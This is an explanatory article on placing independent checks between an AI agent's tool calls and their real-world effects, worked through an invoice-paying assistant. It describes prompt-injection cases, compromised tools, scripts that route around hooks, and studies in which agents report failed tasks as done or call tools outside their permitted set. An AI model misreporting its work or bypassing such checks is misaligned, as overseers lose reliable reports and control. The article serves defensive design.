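# Where to place independent runtime checks on the effects of AI agents' actions

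## How an agent's output becomes a change in the world

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model proposes and feeds the results back to it. Unlike a chatbot, whose answer does nothing until a person acts on it, the agent's program sends emails, moves money or deletes files itself, often with nobody watching. Each of these is an effect, meaning a change or disclosure that someone could observe outside the agent's temporary workspace.

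Upstream rules are safeguards that act early in the process leading to an effect: safety training, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), filters on incoming text, and rules for how the model should plan. A check acts later and sits outside the agent. It allows, refuses, changes or holds a proposed effect, and is meant to stop unauthorised effects even when the agent, its instructions or one of its tools has failed. Where a check can sit depends on how the model's text becomes an effect.

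### An assistant that pays invoices

For example, a firm might use an assistant to pay supplier invoices. The assistant has four tools: `read_mail` reads the accounts inbox; `lookup_supplier` returns a supplier's entry in the firm's register, including the bank account on file; `pay` orders a transfer, given a supplier, an account number and an amount; and `run_script` runs short programs, which the assistant uses for jobs like adding up a spreadsheet of line items. The assistant may pay only suppliers on an approved list, only to the account on file, and no more than 5,000 euros per supplier per day.

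Those conditions form the assistant's grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "grant" to mean a delegation of part of a user's authority under stated conditions. It distinguishes this from tool availability, which determines only what an agent can invoke. In the firm's case, the `pay` tool itself does not prevent a transfer of 50,000 euros to a stranger, even though the grant does not allow one.

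### The path of one payment

For example, a valid invoice for 3,200 euros arrives from an approved supplier. The assistant reads the mail and looks up the supplier. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool's name (`pay`) and its arguments (the supplier, the account number and 3,200). No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request, and the developer's code or the AI company's servers run the operation.

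That code usually belongs to the firm. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs code with the call's arguments, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or more calls. One reply can contain several calls, and the loop repeats as long as the model returns tool calls.

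The sample code in OpenAI's guide compares the tool's name, decodes the arguments and runs the function, with no check between parsing the call and executing it. That is fine for the sample, which only fetches a horoscope, but a developer who copies the pattern for `pay` gets a program that executes any well-formed payment the model writes. Each tool has a schema describing the arguments it accepts, but a typical schema would only require that the amount be a number and the account a string. It would not check that the account belongs to this supplier.

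Next the tool's own code runs. To order a transfer, it needs a credential, a secret such as a token or key that the bank accepts as proof that the request comes from the firm. Credentials often permit much more than the grants do. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records both limits, but the system then issues a credential that amounts to "may send mail". The mail service receives only that credential, so it correctly validates a message to anybody. Similarly, a bank token that covers "may order transfers from this account" omits the supplier list, the account on file and the daily limit, so the bank can't enforce them by verifying the token, however carefully it does so.

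The tool code runs as a process on some machine. It opens a network connection through the operating system and sends the request, normally encrypted, to the bank. The bank's server authenticates the request, applies any rules the bank has, and then produces the effect by changing the bank's records.

After submission, the firm quickly loses ways to stop a payment. Revoking the credential blocks the next request but does not cancel one already sent. Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling it requires the receiving service's cooperation. If the request times out, the firm cannot tell whether the bank executed the order, and a retry may pay the invoice twice.

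Finally, the tool's output goes back into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step, and the loop continues. Tool outputs typically enter that context without any explicit label showing how far to trust them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a single-author review of 116 papers. A stranger's email therefore ends up in the same text as the firm's instructions.

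Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and one kind of code execution on its own servers. The operation has usually finished by the time the customer's program receives the reply, so a check inside the customer's loop comes too late to stop it. If `run_script` were hosted this way, the firm would depend on the provider to limit what a script can reach.

### Three kinds of failure

The agent may make a mistake even when there is no attack. For example, it might confuse two suppliers with similar names, or read a European decimal comma as a thousands separator, and then write a valid call for the wrong payment.

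Text that an agent reads may also steer it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions placed in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. The agent still works as built, but someone other than the user has chosen what it does.

A tool may also be buggy or compromised. The model can call `pay` with the correct account number, for example, and the code behind `pay` can change that number before sending the payment. Chu lists a real case of a malicious tool, a connector called Postmark MCP that leaked users' emails by blind copy. Zhou and Zhang note that a tool can begin forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. A firm's earlier approval of the tool would not cover this new behavior.

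Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem that software engineers have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by separating commands from data, so that the database can never treat the form's contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix, because they have no separate channels for instructions and data. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of one) from all the text so far. Training it to prioritise certain instructions, or marking passages as data, imposes a distinction that the underlying mechanism does not make. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in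 which an attacker gets a privileged program to misuse its privileges.

Injected text has also become harder to recognise. OpenAI cites an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was written as a routine follow-up about restructuring materials. It included, among ordinary-looking action items, a request for the reader's assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI also says that browser agents may encounter injected text in places such as emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages, and that an agent steered by it could, among other things, send money.

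### Why upstream rules do not stop a payment

The firm should write its three conditions into the system prompt, but the prompt only changes which tool calls the model is likely to write. Neither the dispatching program nor the bank reads it. Safety training works the same way, through the model's weights instead of its context. If the model still writes the wrong call and a filter lets it through, none of these measures can stop the payment.

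How often the model writes the wrong call is an empirical question, and developers have measured it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, includes tests in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, look-alike resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to complete it. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when to pause and ask the user. The share of unauthorised transactions changed as follows:

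| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Written rules clearly reduce failures, especially with weaker models. Some failures remain even with the rules, at roughly the same rate everywhere, and the rules did not reduce data leaks on Astra (4.3% without them, 4.5% with them). OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failure, so the percentages do not apply to an ordinary accounts department.

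Models now resist prompt injection much better, which raises the question of whether a later check is still worthwhile. Astra resisted OpenAI's own automated attacks in 99.79% of queries, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 seems to do better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra over 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, but the two figures are not comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one source and 27.0% in the other, so the test sets or conditions must differ.

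These results are good and may be enough for many uses, but there are reasons not to rely on them alone for payments. Attackers can try more than once. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time, and 15 attempts raised that to 20.0%. If Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's test held for hostile invoices, a thousand of them would produce about two wrong payments. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of a little over 2%, even on the generous assumption that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will do. Schneier on Security says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. David C says, more cautiously, that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully mitigate it.

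According to OpenAI, filters on incoming text usually fail to catch the more developed attacks. To classify the restructuring email as malicious, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to recognize it.

None of this protects against a compromised tool. A model that resists every injection still calls `pay`, and `pay` still sends the money elsewhere. Chu proves more generally that a control that reads only the inputs of one layer of an agent system is no better than no control at all at detecting an attack confined to another layer. The proof is short because Chu defines the layers so that they share no inputs. Layers in real systems are not always so separate, but the definition fits a text filter and a tampered payment library well enough.

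Developers themselves recommend limits that don't depend on the model. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can give refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so deterministic systems cap the refunds regardless. David C likewise recommends putting more of the design effort into safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do.

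### The changed bank account

An invoice for 3,200 euros arrives that appears to come from an approved supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks and a new account number. The assistant looks up the supplier, so both the old and new account numbers are in the model's context, and the model writes a call to `pay` with the new one. The supplier is on the list and the amount is under the limit, but the grant doesn't allow payment to the new account.

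The email contains no command that a filter could detect, and it may be genuine, since suppliers sometimes change banks. The payment is unauthorised either way, because the firm allowed payments to the account on file and an outside email cannot authorise a change to that file.

The payment can still fail to happen at several points:

| Point on the path | What exists at that moment | What could stop the payment |
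|---|---|---|
| The mail arrives | Text in an inbox | A filter quarantines the message |
| The model reads it | Text in the model's context | Training or the system prompt leads the model to ask a person |
| The program has parsed the call | A supplier, an account and an amount; no tool code has run | The program compares the account with the register and refuses to dispatch the call |
| `pay` runs | Tool code about to use the bank credential | The tool, or a separate service that keeps the credential, refuses to use it |
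| The request leaves the machine | A process with a connection to the bank | The operating system blocks the connection, or a gateway in front of the bank holds the request |
| The bank receives it | An order the bank has not yet executed | The bank enforces a list of permitted payees or waits for a second approval |
| The bank has executed it | Changed records | Nothing the firm controls; recovery depends on the bank and the recipient |

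The first two rows are upstream rules. The next four are places for a check, and they cover different failures. A comparison at dispatch catches the changed account in the model's call, but it would miss the change if the model had written the correct account and a tampered `pay` had replaced it. If a script run through `run_script` can reach both the bank and the credential, it can order a transfer without calling `pay`, and a check on calls to `pay` alone would miss that transfer. Computer security has long used the term "reference monitor" for a mechanism that every protected operation has to pass.

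The firm could also remove the account number from the arguments and have `pay` fetch it from the register. The model could then no longer supply a wrong account number through `pay`. The firm would instead rely on the tool's code, on the register and whoever can edit it, and on `run_script` having no route to the bank. OpenAI similarly advises developers, for reliability, not to make the model fill in a value the program already has.

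## What counts as an effect, and what a check can see of it

A check on the 3,200-euro payment could inspect five different things, which come into being one after another:

1. The model's stated intention, such as a sentence in its output announcing that it will pay the invoice to the account on file.
2. The tool call: `pay`, with a supplier, an account number and 3,200.
3. The operation: the transfer order that the code behind `pay` sends to the bank.
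4. The change of state: 3,200 euros less in the firm's account and 3,200 more in someone else's.
5. Later consequences: the supplier ships the next order, or a fraudster withdraws the money.

The items on this list can disagree. The account in the call can differ from the one the model announced, a tampered `pay` can turn a correct call into a wrong order, and the bank can accept an order that it later fails to execute. An early check can still stop the payment, but it has to infer the later steps. The bank's records show what happened, but only after the money has gone. The transfer order is normally the last item on the list that the firm can still stop.

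### An outgoing event that others can observe

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) defines effects at the edge of a virtual machine that contains the whole agent, including its tools and any scripts it writes. A monitor outside the machine treats everything that crosses this edge as an event with five parts: a channel (files, network or the user's terminal), a direction, an operation, an outside object and some content. An outgoing event is an effect if releasing it makes it externally observable. Examples include a network request and writing or deleting a file in the user's working directory. Writing a temporary file inside the virtual machine is not an effect, because that file is part of the agent.

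For the payment, the channel is the network, the direction is outward, the object is the bank's server and the content is the order. The event has no field for the tool's name, so an order sent by `pay` looks the same as one sent by a script. A check on such events would therefore catch the script that avoids `pay`, provided that the monitor covers every channel the agent has.

An effect in this sense becomes irreversible when the monitor releases it, which may be after the agent proposes it, so the monitor can hold it back in the meantime. The definition also depends on where someone draws the boundary. Hempel and colleagues leave out harm done by the agent's answer alone. If the assistant tells the accountant that it has paid an invoice when it hasn't, their monitor has nothing to refuse, although the accountant may act on the answer.

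### Four classes of effect

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), a preprint about training small models, sorts tools into four classes by what a call does to the world. A check can use the same classes. The classes and rules here come from the preprint, but the invoice examples are new.

| Class | What a call does | Invoice example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
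| PURE | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Adding up line items | Skip it if the value is already known |
| READ | Looks at state without changing it | `lookup_supplier` returns the account on file | Don't repeat it unless something has been written since |
| WRITE | Changes state in a way someone can correct later | Marking the invoice "checked" in the ledger | Read the state first |
| DESTRUCTIVE | Makes a change nobody can take back: deletes data, reaches people or moves money | `pay` orders a transfer | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

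Kovalenko and Redchych classify an action as WRITE or DESTRUCTIVE by its consequence rather than its mechanism. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but they call it DESTRUCTIVE because the recipient will have read it.

Each tool also carries a flag for idempotence. A tool is idempotent if calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent and paying an invoice is not, though both are DESTRUCTIVE. A third declaration, the footprint, lists the resources a call reads and writes. If an argument is still unknown when the verifier analyses the call, it becomes a wildcard for every possible value.

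*Atomix* (2026) instead sorts effects by whether a later action can undo them and whether the runtime can defer them, which is more useful for recovering from a failed task. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) argue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that no single scale from reversible to irreversible is enough. For example, deleting a file is idempotent, but its result depends on what else happens to the file before and after.

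None of these schemes can give `run_script` a fixed class, because the tool has the same name whether it runs a harmless script that adds up a spreadsheet or a risky one that contacts the bank.

### Declared effects and actual ones

Somebody has to declare an effect's class. Many agents reach other companies' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface that lets a tool's provider attach four hints (read-only, destructive, idempotent and open-world). Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints for 98,291 tools on 4,838 reachable servers in July 2026. Of these tools, 74.0% carried at least one hint, but the share falls to 52.8% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint. The destructive hint has meaning only for tools that aren't marked read-only, and just 12.9% of all tools carried a usable value for it. The protocol doesn't enforce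 any of the hints, and Trofimov and Novikov didn't call the tools, so their census doesn't measure how many of the hints are true.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) puts the problem in two sets. Req(a) is the set of protected effects that action *a* requests, as the monitor has verified them. Eff(S, a) is the set that the action actually produces when it runs in state S. A check that decides on the request is sound only if

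$$\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a).$$

The tampered `pay` breaks this condition, so a check at dispatch approves the payment without making any error in its own logic.

Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts to make declarations precise enough to use. A contract lists the resources an operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data and what it may change in outside systems. A contract for `pay` might list the supplier, account and amount as the data sent, and the bank as the only recipient. Listing effects the tool can't produce will cause false blocks, and omitting real effects will cause misses.

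The check also needs the details of each call. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClosureBound, a design in which a trusted adapter turns each proposed operation into a standard record with fields such as target, recipient, amount and class of data. If the adapter can't produce an unambiguous record, the system denies the operation.

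### Limits lost between the policy and the credential

The firm's grant lost all three of its limits in the translation to a bank token. Zhou and Zhang give a condition that such a translation has to meet. They write *P* for the approved policy, *M(P)* for the credentials and enforcement rules that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ for all the effects that those controls allow. A mapping α restates these effects in the policy's own terms. If Permitted(*P*) stands for the effects that the policy allows, the condition is

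$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq \mathrm{Permitted}(P).$$

Suppose the token is the only control. Then $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ contains every order on the firm's account that the bank would accept, including one for 50,000 euros to a stranger. The mapping α restates that order as "recipient not on the list, account not on file, amount 50,000". The policy permits no such payment, so the condition fails. The condition covers what the controls allow, not only what has happened, so it fails even if the assistant never sends the order, and a month of correct payments would not reveal the fault.

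To fix this, the firm can have the bank enforce the limits, or it can put a gateway in front of the bank, give only the gateway the token, and have it forward only orders that meet all three conditions. The gateway then depends on α being right. If α identifies suppliers by the name written on the order, an order to pay a stranger who uses a supplier's name will pass. The daily limit can't be enforced by checking each payment alone, since two payments of 3,000 euros to one supplier are each acceptable but together exceed 5,000. For limits like this, Zhou and Zhang apply the condition to whole histories of effects instead of single ones.

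The inclusion runs one way only, so controls that block some permitted payments still satisfy the condition, though less useful work gets done. Zhou and Zhang say a program can verify the condition mechanically if the policy and the tools' effect descriptions use a simple enough logic, if α never omits a resource that a call touches, and if the agent has no unmonitored route. Those requirements are demanding for an ordinary accounts department. The condition also takes the policy as given, so if the firm put the wrong supplier on its list, perfect enforcement will still let the agent pay that supplier.

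### Reads, drafts, scripts and updates

Suppose the assistant fetches a web page to look up an exchange rate, and the address it requests contains a supplier's account number. The fetch is a READ and may change nothing on the server, but the server's owner now has the number. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) counts sending governed data across a trust boundary as an effect whenever nobody can undo the disclosure, even if the tool is nominally read-only. Hempel and colleagues also count the fetch as an effect, because others can observe the request. Their monitor searches the whole request, including the address, for values that came from sensitive sources, but it can miss a value that the agent has encoded. A check therefore has to examine what data a call sends and to whom, as well as which of the four classes the call belongs to.

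Whether a saved draft counts as an effect depends on where it is saved. A draft in the agent's temporary folder is not an effect, but one in the firm's shared mailbox is a WRITE, since colleagues can see it and delete it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a runtime that can apply a batch of local changes all together, while holding outgoing messages in an outbox that records whether each one is pending, released or aborted. That works if sending is a separate step from saving. If the mail server sends every draft in a certain folder at noon, saving a draft there amounts to sending it, and a check has to account for the server's rule.

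Scripts that run later raise the same difficulty. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a setup guide leads a coding agent to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone commits code. Writing the file is an effect, but it looks innocent because many legitimate projects install hooks. When the agent's own commit runs the hook, the hook tries to send out a private key, and the monitor blocks that request. If the hook first ran on a colleague's laptop, it would send its request from outside the virtual machine, where this monitor couldn't detect it. The monitor could have blocked only the original write. The same is true of a spreadsheet macro that the invoice assistant saves and a bookkeeper later opens with her own bank access.

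If an update makes `lookup_supplier` also send each query to an analytics company, the call looks the same as before, and a dispatch check compares it with an outdated contract. ClosureBound records the version of the effect contract, which helps if someone issues a new version when the behaviour changes, but a remote provider may not do so. A check on network traffic can detect the new destination if the tool runs on the firm's machines, but not if the provider forwards the data from its own servers.

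### A payment that timed out

Trofimov and Novikov describe a payment that timed out by recording events in the world separately from what the program has observed, with "unknown" as one possible observation. After the timeout, the program can mistakenly send the order again and pay twice, close the invoice although no money moved, or request a refund for a payment that never took place. Waiting avoids all of these errors but leaves the invoice open.

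A better model doesn't solve this. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) points out that the two situations look identical to the agent but call for different next steps, so no policy based on that observation can be right in both. The bank has to either answer a status query or accept an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the bank executes the order only once. Under Zhou and Zhang's approach to shared limits, the firm would count the 3,200 euros as possibly spent until it knows the outcome. Agents left to themselves often repeat the write. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Li (2026) in which frontier agents did so in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

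If the outside system can be queried, a program can run a postcondition check, which tests whether the state is what the action should have produced. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that runs this check before any retry. Its verifier returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper retries only on false. The wrapper was tested in 300 simulated episodes with one model, on two tasks and at three levels of injected faults. At the highest level, it reduced the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20% on a task that sent customers a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% on one that recorded invoices. The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the baseline agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

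The invoice task also shows how much depends on the postcondition. It required a row with the right invoice number and amount, so a ledger containing the invoice twice would still pass. At the highest fault level, the baseline achieved 96% task success even though 76% of its runs had duplicated something.

### What agents claim and what happened

Agents often report success when the state shows failure. The most direct evidence comes from *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), which tested seven models on a live data service spread over several sites. The agents had to copy a file to a named site or delete a file everywhere, and confirm that it was done. A separate program queried the service every three seconds during the 30-second deadline for copying, using a condition fixed in advance. The agent never saw the program's results.

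Of 56 copying trials without injected faults, 23 missed the condition, and the agents reported 21 of those as complete. Of 16 failed deletions, they reported 12 as complete. In 20 of the 21 false copying reports, the agent had read something back first. Six times it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway, five times it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job was submitted successfully, and four times it read the size of the parent folder instead of the file. In five more, the file arrived too late, so the strict deadline accounts for some of the failures.

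Several other studies measured how often failed tasks end in a claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and 1,879 on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed every failure of one agent on a set of command-line tasks. *RUIBench* (2026) and *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots.

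| Study | Setting | Failed tasks that ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Orzechowski and colleagues | Copying files | 21 of 23 |
| Orzechowski and colleagues | Deleting files | 12 of 16 |
| Advani | Customer service, only the agent acts | 45–48% |
| Advani | Telecom support, the user acts too | 3% |
| Advani | AppWorld, runs with explicit claims | 75.8% |
| *Finding the Right Fit* | Command-line tasks | 35 of 45 |
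| *RUIBench* | Robot tasks, two agents | 82.1% and 70.9% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Robot manipulation, three agents | 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% |

These are shares of failures, not of all tasks, and they range too widely to predict a rate for invoices. But they are enough reason not to let a check rely on the agent's own account. Passing that account to a second model doesn't help much. Advani tried five models as judges of the transcripts, and on tau2-bench none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In Orzechowski and colleagues' study, a judge that read only the transcript accepted none of the failed copies, but it accepted only 13 of the 33 successful ones.

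Querying the state works better, but the timing of the query matters. A single query at the moment of the report let through one of the 23 failed copies but nine of the 16 failed deletions. When the researchers released a report only after the separate program had confirmed the condition, 109 of 112 copying trials ended in an accepted report, many after a second attempt, and later queries contradicted none of these reports. The condition covered only the file's size, so a corrupted copy of the right length would have passed.

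Wang measured the benefit of such verification in a simulated environment that sometimes gave the agent a false report of the outcome. Over 144 matched pairs of runs, access to verification cut incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points, though the gain varied greatly among the three models tested. The study is a single-author preprint. Because Wang injected the failures deliberately, the figures measure how well verification works when a failure occurs and don't show how often failures occur.

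However, a postcondition check cannot replace a check on authority. Orzechowski and colleagues' system also blocked 117 calls to tools outside the task's permitted set. Of these, 64 were to an operation that could also place the file, and a file placed that way could have met the postcondition. Similarly, "the supplier has received 3,200 euros" can be true even if the assistant paid with a colleague's credentials.

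### Whether anyone can list the effects

One objection is that effects are too numerous and depend too much on context to write down. `run_script` alone can do anything its machine permits. The same email may be routine or a serious leak, depending on one attached figure. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that postconditions take expert work for each task. Trofimov and Novikov concede that no catalogue of what can go wrong is complete, because outsiders can react to an effect in unlimited ways. For example, a supplier who starts production after receiving a mistaken order won't stop just because the firm withdraws it.

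A check can use an upper bound instead of an exact list of effects. The bound is a set that contains every effect the action could have and perhaps some it couldn't. If the policy permits everything in the set, it permits the actual effects too. ClosureBound takes this approach. It doesn't try to prove what arbitrary code does, and its adapter may overstate an effect and deny the operation as a result. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) applies the same reasoning to claims of completion. If no test ever passes wrongly, the tests together cover the goal, and the model can't declare success by itself, then the system can fail to recognise finished work but can't report unfinished work as done.

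This is logically sound, but it can block many harmless actions. A script with open network access might contact the bank, so a strict check has to refuse even a script that only adds up line items. Hempel and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. A version of their monitor that refused every action it couldn't confirm was allowed by its policy completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for an agent without any defence. They ran each configuration once, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, and other policies would give different figures, but most firms wouldn't accept losing about half the work an undefended agent completes.

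The firm can make checking easier by limiting what its tools can do. Without network access or write access to shared files, `run_script` can do little beyond computing, and the check can let it run. Limiting tools helps less when the check lacks context. An approved supplier may invoice 3,200 euros for goods that never arrived, and a check that has only the recipient, the account and the amount will let the payment through.

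## Where on the path a check should stand

A firm that can't predict what `run_script` will do can still put its check at a point where no prediction is needed. Designers of shared mainframes faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they had to stop one user's program from reading another user's files without knowing in advance what the program would do. Their solution was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

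### Requirements for a reference monitor

A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- The system always invokes it, so no program can reach a protected object another way.
- It is tamper-proof, meaning that the programs it restricts can't alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can be sure that it works or that the system always invokes it.

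Complete mediation is the security engineering rule that a system must check every access to every protected object for authority. Designers easily forget that the rule also covers start-up, maintenance and crash recovery. If the assistant's program queues timed-out orders and another program resends them overnight, those orders need a check too. Complete mediation also restricts the reuse of old decisions. If the firm removes a supplier from its list at noon, a check that relies on an approval from the morning will still let an afternoon payment to that supplier through.

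The requirement that a check always be invoked can conflict with the requirement that it be small enough to analyse completely. On one mainframe of the period, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that limit while it handled input and output for the program. The hardware check was therefore not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have solved this, but the operating system was far too large to analyse.

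The firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. A program that compares an account number with the register can be short enough to read in one sitting. But if it runs only when the model calls `pay`, a script can order a payment without triggering the check. Teaching the program to analyse scripts would make it much larger, and it would still make mistakes. The program can stay small if it runs at a point that every payment has to pass through.

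### When a check stops working

A check fails open if operations go ahead while it is broken, and fails closed if they stop. When a check that fails open crashes, payments continue, including any it would have blocked, so the firm may not notice the crash for weeks. An attacker who can crash such a check can bypass it without having to make a bad payment look legitimate.

If the check fails closed, suppliers don't get paid, somebody complains, and the firm repairs the check. During the outage, the check blocks legitimate payments, and staff are under pressure to route payments around it. Refusing an action is occasionally more dangerous than allowing it. For example, if the assistant is trying to cancel a mistaken standing order, a check that fails closed blocks the cancellation, and the next instalment goes out. The firm can set the behaviour separately for each operation, so that cancellations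 go through during an outage and new payments wait.

A related principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a check should list what it permits and refuse everything else. If the firm leaves a supplier off its list of approved payees, the check refuses a legitimate payment and the supplier soon calls. A list of forbidden payees that omits a fraudster would let the payment through, and nobody would report the mistake.

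Real checks often mix these approaches. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a check that attaches to the client libraries that agent programs use to call models. When a model's reply contains a tool call, AEGIS suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway. The gateway extracts the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks or data leaks, and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a human reviewer. If the arguments are nested too deeply for the gateway to extract everything, it treats the call as suspicious, so in that respect it fails closed.

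The patterns, however, list what is forbidden, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss new kinds of attack. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set they assembled from documented techniques, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 ordinary calls. These figures are of little use in judging how it would handle the invoice with the changed bank account, because nothing in the arguments of that call looks like an attack. Only a policy written by the firm itself that lists the permitted accounts would stop the payment.

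Delay is a weak objection to such a check, since AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call in a local test and a model typically takes at least a second to answer. A firm that deploys one should worry more about what happens if the gateway doesn't respond or the reviewer doesn't decide within the five minutes allowed.

A check's position influences how it fails. AEGIS attaches to the client libraries it detects. If the firm switched to a library that AEGIS doesn't detect, the agent's calls would presumably run unchecked, with no error to alert anybody. By contrast, a service that holds the only copy of the bank credential fails closed without special effort, because nobody can order a payment while the service is down.

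### Six positions compared

A check can stand at six positions between the model and the bank, and each has working examples or prototypes. One is the model's output, where OpenAI runs safety classifiers on its deployed models (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Another is the agent framework's hook, where the surrounding program can run extra code before it executes a tool call. AEGIS stands there.

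Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that place checks in the middle of the path. SUDP gives a service's credentials to a custodian, a separate program that validates the user's approval of an operation and then carries out exactly that operation. The custodian thus makes a decision that the tool's own code would otherwise make. AgentBound confines the processes of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools over the shared protocol. The monitor by Hempel and colleagues encloses a whole virtual machine, and ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests.

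At the far end of the path, the receiving service may have its own checks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public software registry, automatically removed a malicious package that one of Anthropic's models had uploaded.

| Position | What the check receives | Routes that avoid it | Who can switch it off | Example |
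|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | The model's text and proposed calls | Anything that tools and scripts do afterwards | Whoever runs the model, often the AI company | OpenAI's safety classifiers |
| Framework hook | The tool's name and arguments, plus the session's history if the developer supplies it | Calls from outside the program; changes made inside a tool; the actions of a script | Anyone who can edit the agent's program or its settings | AEGIS |
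| Tool's own code | The arguments as the tool is about to use them | Other tools and scripts that have a usable credential | The tool's author and anyone who can update it | SUDP, which moves the decision to a custodian |
| Sandbox or virtual-machine boundary | Files, processes and connections that the enclosed programs use | Tools hosted elsewhere; shared services that can act for the agent | The host machine's administrator | AgentBound |
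| Network exit | The destination, and the content if the exit can decrypt it | Other network connections; tools hosted elsewhere; permitted services that forward requests | The network's administrator | ceLLMate, for browser traffic |
| Receiving service | The complete request, in the service's own terms | Other services that can produce the same effect | The service's owner | PyPI's automatic removal |

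Checks nearer the bottom of the table cover more of the routes to an effect but receive less information about the task. Zhou and Zhang write that systems that confine processes and requests cover paths that a check on tool calls may miss, but that the precision of these systems depends on how well the operator can translate a policy into rules about requests and objects. "Pay only approved suppliers" translates easily into a list of account numbers, but "Don't share anything confidential with outsiders" is much harder to turn into rules about network traffic.

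The column on who can switch a check off matters because the agent may be able to do so. If `run_script` can write to the folder that holds the assistant's own program, a faulty script can remove the hook, perhaps by accident while tidying files. The hook is tamper-proof only if scripts run elsewhere or under an account that can't write to that folder. A check inside `pay` has a different weakness, since a compromised update to the tool replaces the check too.

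### A payment ordered by a script

Suppose the firm installs a hook that compares every call to `pay` with the register. If `pay` returns an error, the model may write a script that contacts the bank directly, and the hook never runs. A second hook on `run_script` would receive a program instead of an account number.

A gateway at the network exit receives the same kind of order by either route, so it can compare the account with the register without analysing the script.

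This works only if the gateway can read the order. Traffic to the bank is normally encrypted, so a gateway that merely forwards it can read little more than the destination, and can only allow or block all traffic to the bank. For the gateway to compare account numbers, the firm has to make the agent's connection end there. The agent sends its order to the gateway, which checks it and opens its own connection to the bank with a credential that the agent doesn't have. If the credential also remains on the agent's machine, or if that machine has another way onto the internet, the script can still avoid the gateway.

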